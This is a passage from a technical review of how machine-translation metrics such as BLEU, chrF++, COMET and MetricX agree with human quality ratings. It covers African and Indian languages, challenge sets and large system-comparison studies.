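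Sai and colleagues first tried crowd workers, but the error marking remained inconsistent even when three raters discussed it or a fourth person merged their versions. The researchers then employed experienced translators, who marked up to five errors per translation under MQM. Singh and colleagues used the same method and had to replace a Punjabi rater whose agreement with the other rater was below 0.5.

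### Good Xhosa and bad Swahili

AfriMTE contains output from only one translation system per language pair. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the human ratings for translations from English. chrF++ compares single words and two-word sequences as well as the character sequences that chrF compares. AfriCOMET is a version of COMET that Wang and colleagues built on AfroXLM-R, which is XLM-R further trained on 17 African languages.

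| Target language | In XLM-R's training text | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET-22 | AfriCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | yes | 0.481 | 0.565 | 0.738 | 0.733 |
| Egyptian Arabic | yes, as Arabic | 0.324 | 0.321 | 0.503 | 0.600 |
| French | yes | 0.246 | 0.280 | 0.489 | 0.526 |
| Somali | yes | 0.161 | 0.279 | 0.474 | 0.546 |
| Hausa | yes | 0.200 | 0.301 | 0.430 | 0.620 |
| Xhosa | yes | 0.090 | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.146 |
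| Igbo | no | 0.339 | 0.424 | 0.373 | 0.616 |
| Kikuyu | no | 0.273 | 0.295 | 0.202 | 0.410 |
| Yoruba | no | 0.210 | 0.204 | 0.150 | 0.365 |
| Twi | no | 0.204 | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.101 |
| Luo | no | 0.182 | 0.279 | 0.062 | 0.359 |

COMET-22 agrees with the raters about as well in Somali as in French, and much better in Swahili. Translation quality probably explains the Swahili result. Wang and colleagues found that the translation model NLLB made almost no errors in Swahili and French, so they used M2M-100, an older and weaker model, for those two languages. The median score for meaning was 59 in Swahili, compared with 100 in Xhosa, where they kept NLLB.

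When at least half the translations have a perfect score, a metric has few differences to rank. This is probably why every metric does badly in Xhosa, even though XLM-R was trained on the language. AfriCOMET's Pearson correlation there is 0.465, but its Spearman correlation is 0.146. Pearson's r gives more weight to large differences, so AfriCOMET apparently scores the few bad Xhosa translations lower even though it cannot order the many good ones.

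In Yoruba, conclusions about how well metrics agree with human ratings depend heavily on the type of text used. Wang and colleagues also had people rate Yoruba translations of IT texts, film reviews, news and TED talks. AfriCOMET's correlation with the human ratings was 0.418 for the IT texts and 0.211 for the news, while chrF++'s ranged from 0.346 for the IT texts to 0.002 for the TED talks.

### Stronger systems in the second Indian study

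The Indian results appear at first to show simply that metrics agree less with human judgment in less-resourced languages. COMET-DA is a version of COMET trained on 0–100 ratings, and COMET-MQM is a version further trained on expert error marks. The figures are Kendall's τ for single translations.

| Language | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET-DA | COMET-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 0.298 | 0.338 | 0.419 | 0.392 |
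| Gujarati | 0.239 | 0.287 | 0.403 | 0.360 |
| Tamil | 0.189 | 0.250 | 0.412 | 0.432 |
| Hindi | 0.168 | 0.205 | 0.390 | 0.370 |
| Marathi | 0.132 | 0.170 | 0.306 | 0.459 |
| Maithili | 0.199 | 0.252 | 0.172 | 0.199 |
| Kannada | 0.103 | 0.145 | 0.281 | 0.290 |
| Punjabi | 0.098 | 0.164 | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| Assamese | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.228 | 0.260 |

The last four rows come from Singh and colleagues. They kept the four systems that were best on average in IndicMT Eval (IndicTrans, NLLB, Google and Bing), added a second version of NLLB, and left out the three worst (mT5, CVIT and mBART). Their translations probably varied less in quality, which alone would lower every metric's correlation.

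The range restriction formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall in correlations a narrower range of quality could explain. The average Pearson correlation of chrF++ fell from 0.348 in the first study to 0.276 in the second. If a narrower range caused that whole fall, the spread of quality shrank to 77% of its former size, and COMET-MQM should have fallen from 0.557 to 0.46. It fell to 0.354, so some of its loss seems specific to the metric, although the two studies also had different raters and references.

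IndicMT Eval's system-level results also show how weak systems can make a high correlation misleading. In Marathi, BLEU's Pearson correlation over the seven systems was 0.912, but its τ was only 0.143, meaning it ordered 12 of the 21 pairs correctly, when chance would give 10 or 11.

### Noisy ratings in Hausa

SSA-MTE has several systems per language and a separate measure of the raters' agreement, so it allows a closer look at the ratings themselves. The table gives Spearman correlations. The AfriCOMET column shows results for a newer version of that metric, whose encoder covers 76 languages. SSA-COMET is the same metric with SSA-MTE's training ratings added.

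| Target language | Between two raters | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET-22 | AfriCOMET | SSA-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 0.776 | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.263 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| Twi | 0.772 | 0.364 | 0.502 | 0.328 | 0.596 | 0.700 |
| Luo | 0.724 | 0.465 | 0.612 | 0.361 | 0.693 | 0.773 |
| Amharic | 0.653 | 0.352 | 0.441 | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.629 |
| Wolof | 0.648 | 0.476 | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.518 | 0.732 |
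| Ewe | 0.612 | 0.311 | 0.426 | 0.330 | 0.550 | 0.670 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.580 | 0.181 | 0.414 | 0.198 | 0.237 | 0.327 |
| Yoruba | 0.520 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.349 | 0.476 | 0.558 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.513 | 0.392 | 0.459 | 0.335 | 0.532 | 0.602 |
| Hausa | 0.476 | 0.312 | 0.402 | 0.405 | 0.476 | 0.502 |

SSA-COMET matches human ratings best in the languages where the two raters agree most with each other. Across the nine languages other than Emakhuwa, the correlation between rater agreement and the metric's own correlation with the ratings is 0.88 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.98). SSA-COMET appears much weaker in Hausa than in Kikuyu, even though Hausa has far more text.

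Correcting for noise in the ratings removes much of that difference. Each test translation has a single rating, so the Pearson correlation between the two raters estimates that rating's reliability. This correlation is 0.406 in Hausa and 0.735 in Kikuyu. Dividing SSA-COMET's Pearson correlations of 0.514 and 0.764 by the square roots of these figures gives 0.81 and 0.89. The correction is rough. In Kinyarwanda it gives an impossible correlation of 1.14, perhaps because the researchers removed some inconsistent ratings after measuring agreement.

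Raters can disagree without being careless. English–Zulu had the lowest agreement of all, at 0.107, and Li and colleagues note that its translations scored relatively well. The raters may have disagreed because there were few clear differences between good translations. Kikuyu's translations scored far lower, and raters can easily agree on obvious failures. Measuring how much of the disagreement comes from the raters and how much from the texts would require several ratings of translations from a similar range of quality in each language.

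### Languages missing from the encoder

COMET-22's correlation with the human ratings does not follow the raters' agreement in this way. In Luo, two raters agreed at 0.724 and SSA-COMET correlated with the ratings at 0.773, but COMET-22 reached only 0.361. All three figures come from the same raters and protocol, and both metrics scored the same translations, so the low correlation is a fault of COMET-22 and not of the ratings.

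A likely cause is that its encoder, XLM-R, was not trained on Luo and so represents it poorly. The AfriMTE results support this. COMET-22's correlation averages 0.451 for the six target languages in XLM-R's training text and 0.177 for the other five, a fall of 61%. For chrF++, which has no encoder, the averages are 0.318 and 0.276, a fall of 13%. Noisier ratings for the five languages would not explain this difference, because they would lower both metrics' correlations by the same proportion. Nor would a narrower range of quality, because it would lower the weaker correlation by a larger proportion, and chrF++ has the weaker correlation in the first six languages.

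Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of the encoder by training the same metric on the same ratings, once with XLM-R and once with AfroXLM-R. With AfroXLM-R, the correlation rose from 0.413 to 0.592 in Igbo and from 0.193 to 0.287 in Yoruba, two languages that only AfroXLM-R covers. However, it also rose by about 0.1 in Hausa and Xhosa, which both encoders cover, and in Kikuyu and Luo, which neither covers. Coverage of the language itself therefore explains only part of the gain, and text in related languages may also help. In Swahili, the correlation fell from 0.739 to 0.688.

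In Maithili, XLM-R-based COMET did worse than chrF++, even though it was trained on ratings for Hindi, a closely related language with the same script. Singh and colleagues replaced XLM-R with IndicBERT, a model with half as many layers whose training text includes Maithili. With the same training ratings, τ for Maithili rose from 0.221 to 0.380. It rose much less for Kannada and Assamese, and fell from 0.293 to 0.259 for Punjabi.

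Neither SSA-COMET's encoder, which covers 76 languages, nor its training ratings include Emakhuwa, a language spoken in Mozambique. chrF++ beats SSA-COMET on Emakhuwa, 0.414 to 0.327, but SSA-COMET is far ahead in every other language.

### Word pieces, word endings and references

Encoders can also fail on a language because of how they split words. XLM-R has a fixed set of word pieces, and words from a language with little training text tend to break into many short pieces that mean little on their own. Neither the African nor the Indian studies measured how much this lowers a metric's agreement with people. AfroXLM-R is XLM-R with further training, so it probably splits Igbo words similarly. Its large gain in Igbo therefore suggests that better splitting isn't always necessary.

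Word endings are a more obvious problem for BLEU in many African and Indian languages, as they are in Finnish. chrF++ agrees better with human ratings than BLEU does in every SSA-MTE language and all nine Indian ones. The gap is largest in Emakhuwa, where chrF++ scores 0.414 and BLEU scores 0.181.

Rich morphology doesn't predict where string-based metrics do badly. Malayalam, a Dravidian language, builds long words from many parts, yet both BLEU and chrF++ correlated best with human judgment in Malayalam, out of the nine languages. BLEU did worse in Hindi, whose words are simpler. Differences in the quality of the translations or references could easily outweigh the effect of grammar in a comparison like this.

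Metrics could also miss grammatical errors. Sai and colleagues separated translations that had only accuracy errors from those that had only fluency errors, such as bad grammar or spelling, and most metrics agreed better with the raters on the first group. A wrong word ending affects only a few characters and probably changes the embedding very little, but a native speaker notices it at once. The African results would not show this weakness because the raters scored only meaning.

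Evidence on the quality of the references is less complete. Sai and colleagues had the Gujarati references rated instead of mBART's Gujarati output, which was an unreadable mixture of scripts. The raters found errors in the references, mostly less severe than those in the machine translations. When Singh and colleagues later trained a metric on IndicMT Eval, they found that some references belonged to different source sentences. A mismatched reference makes any string-based metric's score for that sentence meaningless, so BLEU and chrF++ may be somewhat better in these languages than the published correlations suggest.

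The reference-free metric CometKiwi reached a τ of 0.344 in Assamese and 0.371 in Kannada, higher than any reference-based metric without extra training on Indian ratings. In Maithili, its τ was only 0.115. Poor references may have lowered the reference-based metrics' correlations in Assamese and Kannada, but an encoder trained on little Maithili cannot reliably compare a source with its translation.

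### What local ratings added

Training on SSA-MTE's ratings raised the average correlation with human judgment from 0.538 for AfriCOMET to 0.626 for SSA-COMET. Wolof gained the most, from 0.518 to 0.732, followed by Ewe and Twi. Amharic and Hausa gained less than 0.03. In Amharic and Kinyarwanda, Google's MetricX-24 still had a slightly higher correlation than SSA-COMET, although it was not trained on the new ratings.

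These gains may not carry over to other test data. SSA-COMET's test translations come from different articles than its training translations, but the same two people per language rated both sets, and mostly the same six systems produced them. The metric could have learned those raters' habits or those systems' typical mistakes. AfriMTE's texts come from Wikipedia instead of news sites, but both of its translation systems are among those six. On that data, SSA-COMET's average Spearman correlation was 0.507, compared with AfriCOMET's 0.505.

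The clearest case is Twi, where the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.596 to 0.700 on SSA-MTE's test translations but fell from 0.209 to 0.194 on AfriMTE with 4,820 Twi ratings added to the training data. Li and colleagues regard the AfriMTE results as evidence that SSA-COMET is robust, and its average Pearson correlation there did rise from 0.543 to 0.589. But outside their own data set, the new ratings made almost no difference to how well the metric ranked translations by quality.

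An earlier attempt also had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues added 30,021 ratings of African-language translations from WMT 2022 to about a million ratings for other languages, AfriCOMET's Pearson correlation rose from 0.548 to 0.615, but its Spearman correlation fell from 0.441 to 0.399. The added ratings covered 46 language pairs but only 99 source sentences, with one rater per translation. The researchers suspect this was too little variety.

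Training on IndicMT Eval raised COMET-MQM's average τ across five Indian languages from 0.367 to 0.393 on translations held back from training. Hindi gained most, from 0.370 to 0.419. In Malayalam, the trained metric's τ of 0.416 was still slightly below COMET-DA's 0.421. When Sai and colleagues left the tested language out of the training data, the average was 0.379. Nearly half of the small gain therefore came from ratings of the other four languages, which is encouraging for languages that have no raters.

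Singh and colleagues tried this on their four languages. Training on the IndicMT Eval ratings raised COMET-DA's average τ from 0.245 to 0.283 but lowered COMET-MQM's from 0.254 to 0.234. They also created between 6,000 and 44,000 artificial examples per language by inserting errors into correct translations. Using these brought no consistent improvement, and adding more made the results worse.

### Ranking by chrF++ alone

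SSA-MTE's test translations became part of the WMT25 metrics task, with Portuguese–Nyanja as an eleventh language pair. *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 12,768 translations, each rated by one person. Of the 18 baselines and submitted metrics, 11 had an average Spearman correlation below 0.4. chrF reached 0.506, compared with 0.467 for MetricX-25 (0.490 for its best variant), 0.363 for COMET-22 and 0.244 for COMETKiwi-22.

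chrF had some help. When Li and colleagues built SSA-MTE, they removed translations that the raters had put in the top fifth and chrF in the bottom fifth, and the reverse. They meant to catch careless ratings, but the same filter also hides some of chrF's worst mistakes. If chrF's unfiltered correlation were 0.40 and both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, the filter would remove about 3% of the translations and raise the correlation to 0.46. That is less than half of chrF's lead over COMET-22, so chrF would probably still have come out ahead.

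*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* combines up to five scores for most language pairs, from two LLM judges and three learned metrics, but uses chrF++ alone for Bhojpuri and Maasai. The WMT25 organisers explain that nobody had established how reliable the other metrics were in these languages, and that good human references were available. They acknowledge that chrF++ has often correlated poorly with human judgment.

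Results for Maithili, a close relative of Bhojpuri, partly support the choice. For single translations, chrF++ agreed with the raters better than COMET-DA, COMET-MQM or the smaller CometKiwi did. But CometKiwi-XL, one of the metrics the organisers dropped, reached a τ of 0.300, compared with 0.252 for chrF++. The organisers also needed to rank whole systems, and BLEU, another string-based metric, later agreed well with the human ranking in Bhojpuri.

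The decision had a lasting effect because the preliminary ranking determined which systems people would rate. In Bhojpuri, people rated 18 of the 35 systems, and those 18 had chrF++ scores from 28.2 to 40.6. For the other 17, the chrF++ ranking became the official result. Most of them were probably poor, and one scored only 2.3. But if chrF++ undervalued a good system because its wording differed from the reference, the human evaluation could not correct the mistake.

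## Controlled tests of metrics

Ordinary translation data rarely show why a metric agrees less with people in one language than in another, because the systems, raters and references also differ between languages. A controlled test changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. Often the researchers made the translations themselves and know which one is better, so noisy ratings can't explain why a metric ranks them wrongly.

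Many of these tests are challenge sets, which are collections of translations built to expose weaknesses in metrics. Research groups submit them to WMT, and the metrics in the evaluation task score them along with the normal test data.

### From nonsense to usable translations

Most systems at WMT are strong, so a metric can do well there without scoring any very bad translations. *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)* (Lo, Larkin and Knowles, 2023) therefore added weak systems. The researchers trained ordinary translation models and saved copies throughout training. The earliest copies write repetitive nonsense, and later ones gradually improve. For each of four language pairs, the researchers picked six or twelve copies with BLEU scores ranging from below 1 to between 20 and 30, and read samples to check that quality generally rose from one copy to the next.

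Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024), in *MSLC24*, repeated the test with English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, used only Japanese–Chinese. Quality differed so much that a competent metric should have ranked the copies correctly, but several did not:

| Edition | Metric | Scores for the weak systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GEMBA-MQM | almost all at the lowest possible value |
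| 2023 | MaTESe | some systems in reverse order |
| 2024 | xCOMET, GEMBA-ESA | nearly the same for all |
| 2024 | PrismRef | the worst system above some better ones |
| 2025 | COMETKiwi-22, MetricX-25 | some of the weakest systems in the wrong order |
| 2025 | UvA-MT | the worst system about level with strong WMT systems |

GEMBA-MQM's scores are flat partly because its scale stops at 25 penalty points, as expert MQM scores normally do. A human expert using the same limit would also give a bad translation and complete nonsense the same score.

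UvA-MT's failure is worse because the system it scored so highly produces almost unreadable text. UvA-MT's score is the average probability that the language model Gemma 3 assigns to the words of the translation. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which probably explains the high score. The comparison with the WMT systems is approximate because the metrics scored shorter segments from those systems but whole documents from the weak ones.

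The metrics are less accurate on very poor output. Range restriction can't explain these errors, because a wide range of quality should make ranking easier. This matters most for low-resource languages, where a developer's first systems may be this weak. A metric that did well on WMT's strong systems may misrank these weaker ones.

Weak output also revealed a fault in Calibri-COMET22, a variant of COMET, that did not show in the WMT systems alone. The metric gave the English–German segments 1,673 different scores, but two of these occurred 210 and 206 times, mostly for the weak systems. COMET's most frequent score occurred seven times. Other metrics gave the segments that shared these two scores a wide range of scores, so the repetition did not come from the translations.

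### Empty and wrong-language output

Translation systems sometimes return nothing. For the 2024 edition, Knowles and colleagues paired empty outputs with real English sources ranging from a punctuation mark to a paragraph. BLEU and chrF always scored them 0. COMET-22 gave lower scores when more text was missing, which is reasonable because omitting a paragraph matters more than omitting a comma. But MetricX-24 and xCOMET gave empty outputs middling to high scores, and GEMBA-ESA usually gave them its lowest score but occasionally its highest. In 2025, MetricX-25 still scored them around the middle of its range.

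The researchers also tested whether metrics give lower scores to text in the wrong language. For ten English passages, they compared a second human translation into German, an accurate Spanish translation, and a mixture of the two. The task was to translate into German, so the German version should score highest and the Spanish one lowest. The table shows how many times out of ten each metric scored the first text at least as high as the second.

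| Metric | German against Spanish | Mixture against Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU and chrF | 10 | 10 |
| GEMBA-ESA (no reference) | 10 | 10 |
| COMET-22 | 10 | 3 |
| MetricX-24 | 10 | 2 |
| MetricX-24 (no reference) | 10 | 0 |
| xCOMET (no reference) | 6 | 2 |
| CometKiwi (no reference) | 4 | 1 |

CometKiwi scored the Spanish translation above the German one for six of the ten passages. With so few passages, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, but even 26% would be a serious fault. The 2025 test used 18 Japanese segments to be translated into Chinese. COMETKiwi-22 scored a purely English translation above a mixture of English and Chinese for 17 of the segments, and MetricX-25 did so for 16. An LLM judge based on Gemma scored the mixture higher for all 18.

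Knowles and colleagues acknowledge that how to score a mixture depends on who will read it. But an English text is plainly the wrong answer when the task is to translate into Chinese. The English and Spanish texts were accurate translations, so their only real fault was the language. This supports the explanation that reference-free metrics failed in Egyptian Arabic because they give high scores to a good translation into whichever language or variety the system uses.

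Telling a metric which variety to expect may not help. In another small test, the researchers labelled English output as British, American or just English, and the label did not change which spelling each metric scored higher. COMETKiwi-22 scored the American version higher in nine of 20 cases and the British version higher in another nine.

Some metrics can give the same translation different scores. In 2024, the metrics scored one system's output both in the challenge set and in the normal test data. BLEU and chrF gave identical scores. For the reference-free MetricX-24, the largest difference in English–German was 7.3% of its score range. PrismRef had one difference of 98.9%, probably because its scores depend on the surrounding document and the challenge set left out document boundaries. Any random part of this variation adds to a metric's error and makes systems of similar quality harder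 to rank.

### The same number of errors in nine languages

Comparing a metric's scores between languages requires translations of equal quality in each. *XQ-MEval* (2026) starts from 102 English sentences with carefully checked human translations into nine languages. GPT-4o inserted major errors into these translations one at a time, by adding information, leaving something out, changing the meaning or leaving a phrase in English. Native speakers rejected faulty insertions, and the researchers then combined up to five errors in one sentence. A translation with three errors loses 15 MQM points in every language, so its metric score should be similar across languages.

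The average scores, multiplied by 100, differed widely:

| Target language | COMET, 1 error | COMET, 5 errors | xCOMET, 1 error | xCOMET, 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala | 92.5 | 79.6 | 69.7 | 20.3 |
| Japanese | 92.6 | 77.1 | 81.1 | 31.9 |
| Indonesian | 91.7 | 77.4 | 84.4 | 36.2 |
| Lao | 88.2 | 71.2 | 63.7 | 21.0 |
| French | 86.5 | 64.8 | 82.2 | 30.0 |
| German | 87.4 | 64.4 | 91.5 | 55.0 |

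COMET's average score for Sinhala sentences with three major errors is 85.9, almost the same as for French sentences with one. xCOMET scores German sentences with three errors at 74.0, higher than Sinhala sentences with one. Researchers often compare multilingual systems by averaging scores across languages, but because of these differences, the average depends partly on which languages each system does well in.

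The errors may not be equally harmful in every language, because GPT-4o chose where to insert them separately for each translation. But this can't explain why, with five errors, COMET scores Sinhala highest of the nine languages and xCOMET scores it lowest, so at least one of the two metrics must be biased.

xCOMET's scores for Lao and Sinhala are probably low because its underlying language model was trained on far less text in those languages than in Indonesian or Vietnamese. A lack of expert ratings doesn't explain the difference. All four languages lack the error-based ratings used to train such metrics, but xCOMET scores Indonesian and Vietnamese about as high as French.

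The paper measures disagreement between languages as the standard deviation of their average scores divided by the mean. For xCOMET, this ratio rises from 10% with one error to 29% with five, mostly because the mean falls. The standard deviation itself grows only from about 8 to 10 points, so the ratio overstates how much the bias grows as quality falls. COMET's standard deviation more than doubles, from about 2.2 to 5.5 points.

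A fixed difference in a metric's scores between languages does not affect how it ranks systems within one language, but a difference in its sensitivity to errors can. As the number of errors in a translation rises from one to five, COMET's score falls by 21.7 points in French but only 12.9 in Sinhala. If the random noise in its scores is equally large in both languages, COMET will rank Sinhala translations less reliably.

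The researchers corrected the scores by subtracting each language's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For systems averaged over nine languages, this raised COMET's Kendall's τ with the known quality from 0.89 to 0.93, although the wide gaps between quality levels inflate both values. For single translations, τ rose from 0.42 to 0.48. The correction works here because every language has the same number of errors. Using the mean and standard deviation of ordinary system output would also remove real differences in quality between the languages.

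*ACES* (2022), a challenge set by Chantal Amrhein, Nikita Moghe and Liane Guillou, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It covers 68 kinds of error in 146 translation directions, and the multilingual metrics generally performed well on language pairs that were new to them. However, it tests whether a metric scores a correct translation above a faulty one in the same language. A metric can pass that test and still give very different scores to equally good translations in two languages.

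### Metrics that lack essential information

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced the sentinel metrics that WMT now uses to check its own evaluation. Each sentinel is a neural model trained on human ratings that sees only the source, only the translation or only the reference. WMT25 used the source-only and translation-only versions. If a sentinel agrees well with people, an ordinary learned metric may also owe some of its agreement to patterns it can pick up without comparing the translation with the source or reference.

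Suppose two translations of an easy sentence have human scores of 96 and 92, and two of a hard sentence have 64 and 60. A sentinel metric that uses only the source sentence gives the easy pair 90 each and the hard pair 50 each. Its Pearson correlation with the human scores over all four translations is 0.99, even though it can't rank the two translations of either sentence. Its scores reflect only that hard sentences tend to have worse translations. An ordinary metric can use the same pattern, for instance by giving long sentences lower scores. Perrella and colleagues therefore recommended comparing only translations of the same source, as WMT does.

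That rule keeps the source-only and reference-only sentinels from ranking high, because they give all translations of a sentence the same score, but it can't do the same for the translation-only sentinel. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, which compares ways of measuring segment-level agreement, that sentinel ranks from sixth to sixteenth among the metrics, depending on the measure. A high rank suggests that the measure is flawed but doesn't prove it, because fluent text often comes from better systems.

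At the system level, the source-only sentinel scored 0.509 at WMT25 and the translation-only sentinel 0.572. WMT25 was therefore a fairly good test in this respect, because a metric couldn't score well using the translation alone. But when Lavie and colleagues excluded the systems that developers may have tuned to a metric, the translation-only sentinel rose to 0.684. COMET-22 scored 0.770 on the same systems, so the translation-only sentinel achieved about two thirds of COMET-22's advantage over the source-only sentinel. COMET-22 may well use the source and reference, but its agreement with human judgment is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

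The rise from 0.572 to 0.684 also gives a clue about tuning. The sentinel and COMET-22 use the same kind of language model and were trained on similar ratings. If the sentinel also overrated the tuned systems, part of their gain from tuning probably came from writing in a style that such models score highly, whether or not the meaning is right.

### Unfamiliar subjects and different references

Learned metrics are trained mostly on human ratings of news and other general text. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024), Vilém Zouhar and colleagues tested metrics on biomedical translations in eleven language pairs, comparing their scores with errors marked by experts. In this unfamiliar domain, metrics trained on human ratings lost much more agreement with human judgment than metrics without that training, such as BLEU and BERTScore.

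The other metrics act as a control. If the biomedical systems had been closer in quality, or the experts less consistent, all the metrics should have agreed less with human ratings. Learned metrics lost more agreement than the others, which suggests that their training is the cause. This loss also makes languages harder to compare, because the only ratings for a low-resource language may cover a different kind of text from the one a developer wants to translate.

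Markus Freitag, David Grangier and Isaac Caswell had linguists paraphrase the reference translations used to score the English–German systems of WMT 2019 (*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, 2020). BLEU and the other metrics they tried agreed better with the human ratings when they used the paraphrased references. The WMT organisers also had linguists paraphrase references for their 2020 data.

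The systems, ratings and metrics were unchanged, so neither a narrow range of quality nor noisy raters can explain the improvement. BLEU's apparent failure on strong systems was partly due to its reference. At WMT21, replacing a faulty Chinese–English reference with a corrected one had the same effect as paraphrasing.

Agrawal and colleagues found a related problem in translations that experts had marked as free of errors. BLEU and chrF gave these translations the lowest scores of all the metrics, possibly because both metrics rely too heavily on one reference. The choice of reference may matter less for very weak systems. When Lo and colleagues switched to a better reference for Hebrew and English, the BLEU scores of their weak systems covered a similar range, but they don't say whether any systems changed rank.

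### Invented errors and real ones

Controlled tests show what can make a metric fail, but not how often this happens with current systems. A half-trained model that repeats itself makes different errors from a modern language model, which is more likely to write fluently but get a detail wrong. A metric that misranks half-trained models may therefore still rank modern systems well.

The sentences in *XQ-MEval* are artificial in a different way, because they match the reference word for word apart from the inserted errors. Real translations also differ from the reference in harmless ways, which string-based metrics penalise, so the test makes these metrics look better than they are. The four kinds of error inserted make up only 46% of the errors that experts mark in real translations, and they don't include errors of grammar or style. Sentences with several major errors are also unusual now,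 and the researchers found very few in the English–Spanish ratings from WMT 2024.

Real data provided some support, since translations with similar expert penalties received different scores in English–German and English–Russian, especially from xCOMET. The proposed correction raised COMETKiwi's correlation with the expert ranking of real English–German and English–Spanish systems only from 0.451 to 0.468, too small a gain to show that the correction helps in practice.

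Of these failures, wrong-language output is the best confirmed outside controlled tests. Metrics selected Russian texts as Kazakh references for WMT 2026, and those texts came from real systems that had not been instructed to produce errors.

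## Large collections of system comparisons: how big a score difference must be

When a new version of a translation system scores higher than the old one, its developers usually want to know whether people would prefer its translations. The closest measure of this is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric orders as people do. But one language pair at WMT has only about 190 pairs of systems, too few to show how accuracy changes with the size of the score difference. Microsoft has collected thousands of comparisons between systems while developing its own translation systems.

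### Thousands of comparisons at Microsoft

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, analysed 2.3 million human judgments of 4,380 systems. The data cover 101 languages in 232 translation directions and contain 3,344 pairs of systems. Raters compared each translation with its source and scored it from 0 to 100, typically scoring about 500 sentences per evaluation. About half of the pairs (1,717) differed significantly at the 5% level in a paired test.

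The table shows pairwise accuracy for all pairs and for three groups of pairs, divided by how clearly the human ratings separated the two systems. The figures for pairs without a significant difference can be calculated from the other columns.

| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | Not significant (1,627) | p from 0.001 to 0.05 (541) | p below 0.001 (1,176) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, 2020 version | 83.4% | 70% | 90.6% | 99.2% |
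| COMET, reference-free | 83.2% | 70% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 64% | 81.0% | 97.4% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 61% | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 60% | 74.3% | 94.6% |

A metric's accuracy ranges from almost always right to not much better than a coin toss, depending on which pairs of systems are compared. When people see a very clear difference between two systems, even BLEU ranks them correctly about 19 times in 20, and COMET's accuracy is less than five percentage points higher. The choice of metric matters most in the middle group, where the difference is probably real but modest and COMET's accuracy is 16 points higher than BLEU's.

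Accuracy is low on the pairs without a significant difference partly because the human order of two such systems may itself be wrong. That order still carries some information, since COMET agrees with it 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

BLEU scored the worse system higher in 203 of the 1,717 system pairs whose human scores differed significantly. The worse system's median lead in those 203 cases was 1.3 points, more than many researchers would have required before claiming an improvement. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, reviewed 769 papers and found that most relied on the size of the score difference instead of testing its significance. They also showed that replacing a single sentence in a system's output with an empty line or one word repeated many times could change BLEU for the whole test set by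 as much as 6.8 points.

### From a score difference to expected agreement

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, extended the Microsoft data to 6,530 pairs and worked out how often people agree with a score difference of a given size. For a BLEU difference of 1 point, for example, they took the 300 pairs with differences closest to 1 and counted how many BLEU had ordered as people did. Repeating this along the whole scale gives a jagged line, because an accuracy of 80% measured on 300 pairs has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. They smoothed it with the curve

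accuracy = a / (1 + e^(–bx))

where x is the score difference, b sets how fast accuracy rises, and a is the ceiling it approaches. The table gives the differences at which the fitted curves reach three levels of accuracy, with all metrics on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Metric | 65% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.06 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 0.76 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
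| COMETKiwi-22 (no reference) | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.56 | 1.24 | 1.99 |

A 1-point gain is therefore weak evidence in BLEU and strong evidence in COMET-22, partly because COMET-22 uses only a small part of its scale. Rescaling the scores would not make the two metrics equivalent, because they also differ in how often they agree with human judgment. The published thresholds imply that this agreement reaches at most about 89% for BLEU and 96% for COMET-22, so no BLEU difference is as strong evidence as 1 point of COMET-22. The metrics can also rank two systems differently. In one pair from WMT 2023, the system that people judged better scored 1.0 point lower in BLEU but 5.9 points higher in chrF and 1.9 points higher in COMET-22.

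The curve is less trustworthy near zero. At x = 0 it always gives half the ceiling, or 44% for BLEU, although accuracy should be 50% when two systems have equal scores. BLEU's published threshold of 0.27 points for 50% accuracy comes from this formula and doesn't mean that smaller differences usually favor the system humans rate lower.

A lead of 2 BLEU points was right about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built them. The systems' origin affected COMETKiwi-22 much less. A likely explanation is that a system and its successor use similar wording, so BLEU wrongly rewards or penalises both in the same way. These errors cancel out in the score difference, but not when the systems are unrelated.

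Selection may also contribute, because developers probably send a new version to human raters mainly when its scores have improved. If most such versions really are better, any metric that favours the newer one will look accurate, so the 90% may be too optimistic for unscreened versions.

Kocmi and colleagues had too little data to examine individual language pairs, so they compared groups of them. Accuracy at a given score difference was similar for translation into and out of English. For pairs involving Chinese, Japanese or Korean, COMETKiwi-22 behaved much as it did elsewhere, but chrF did not. A check on 1,414 system pairs from WMT 2022 and 2023 supported the overall pattern, though COMET-22 was more accurate there than its thresholds predicted.

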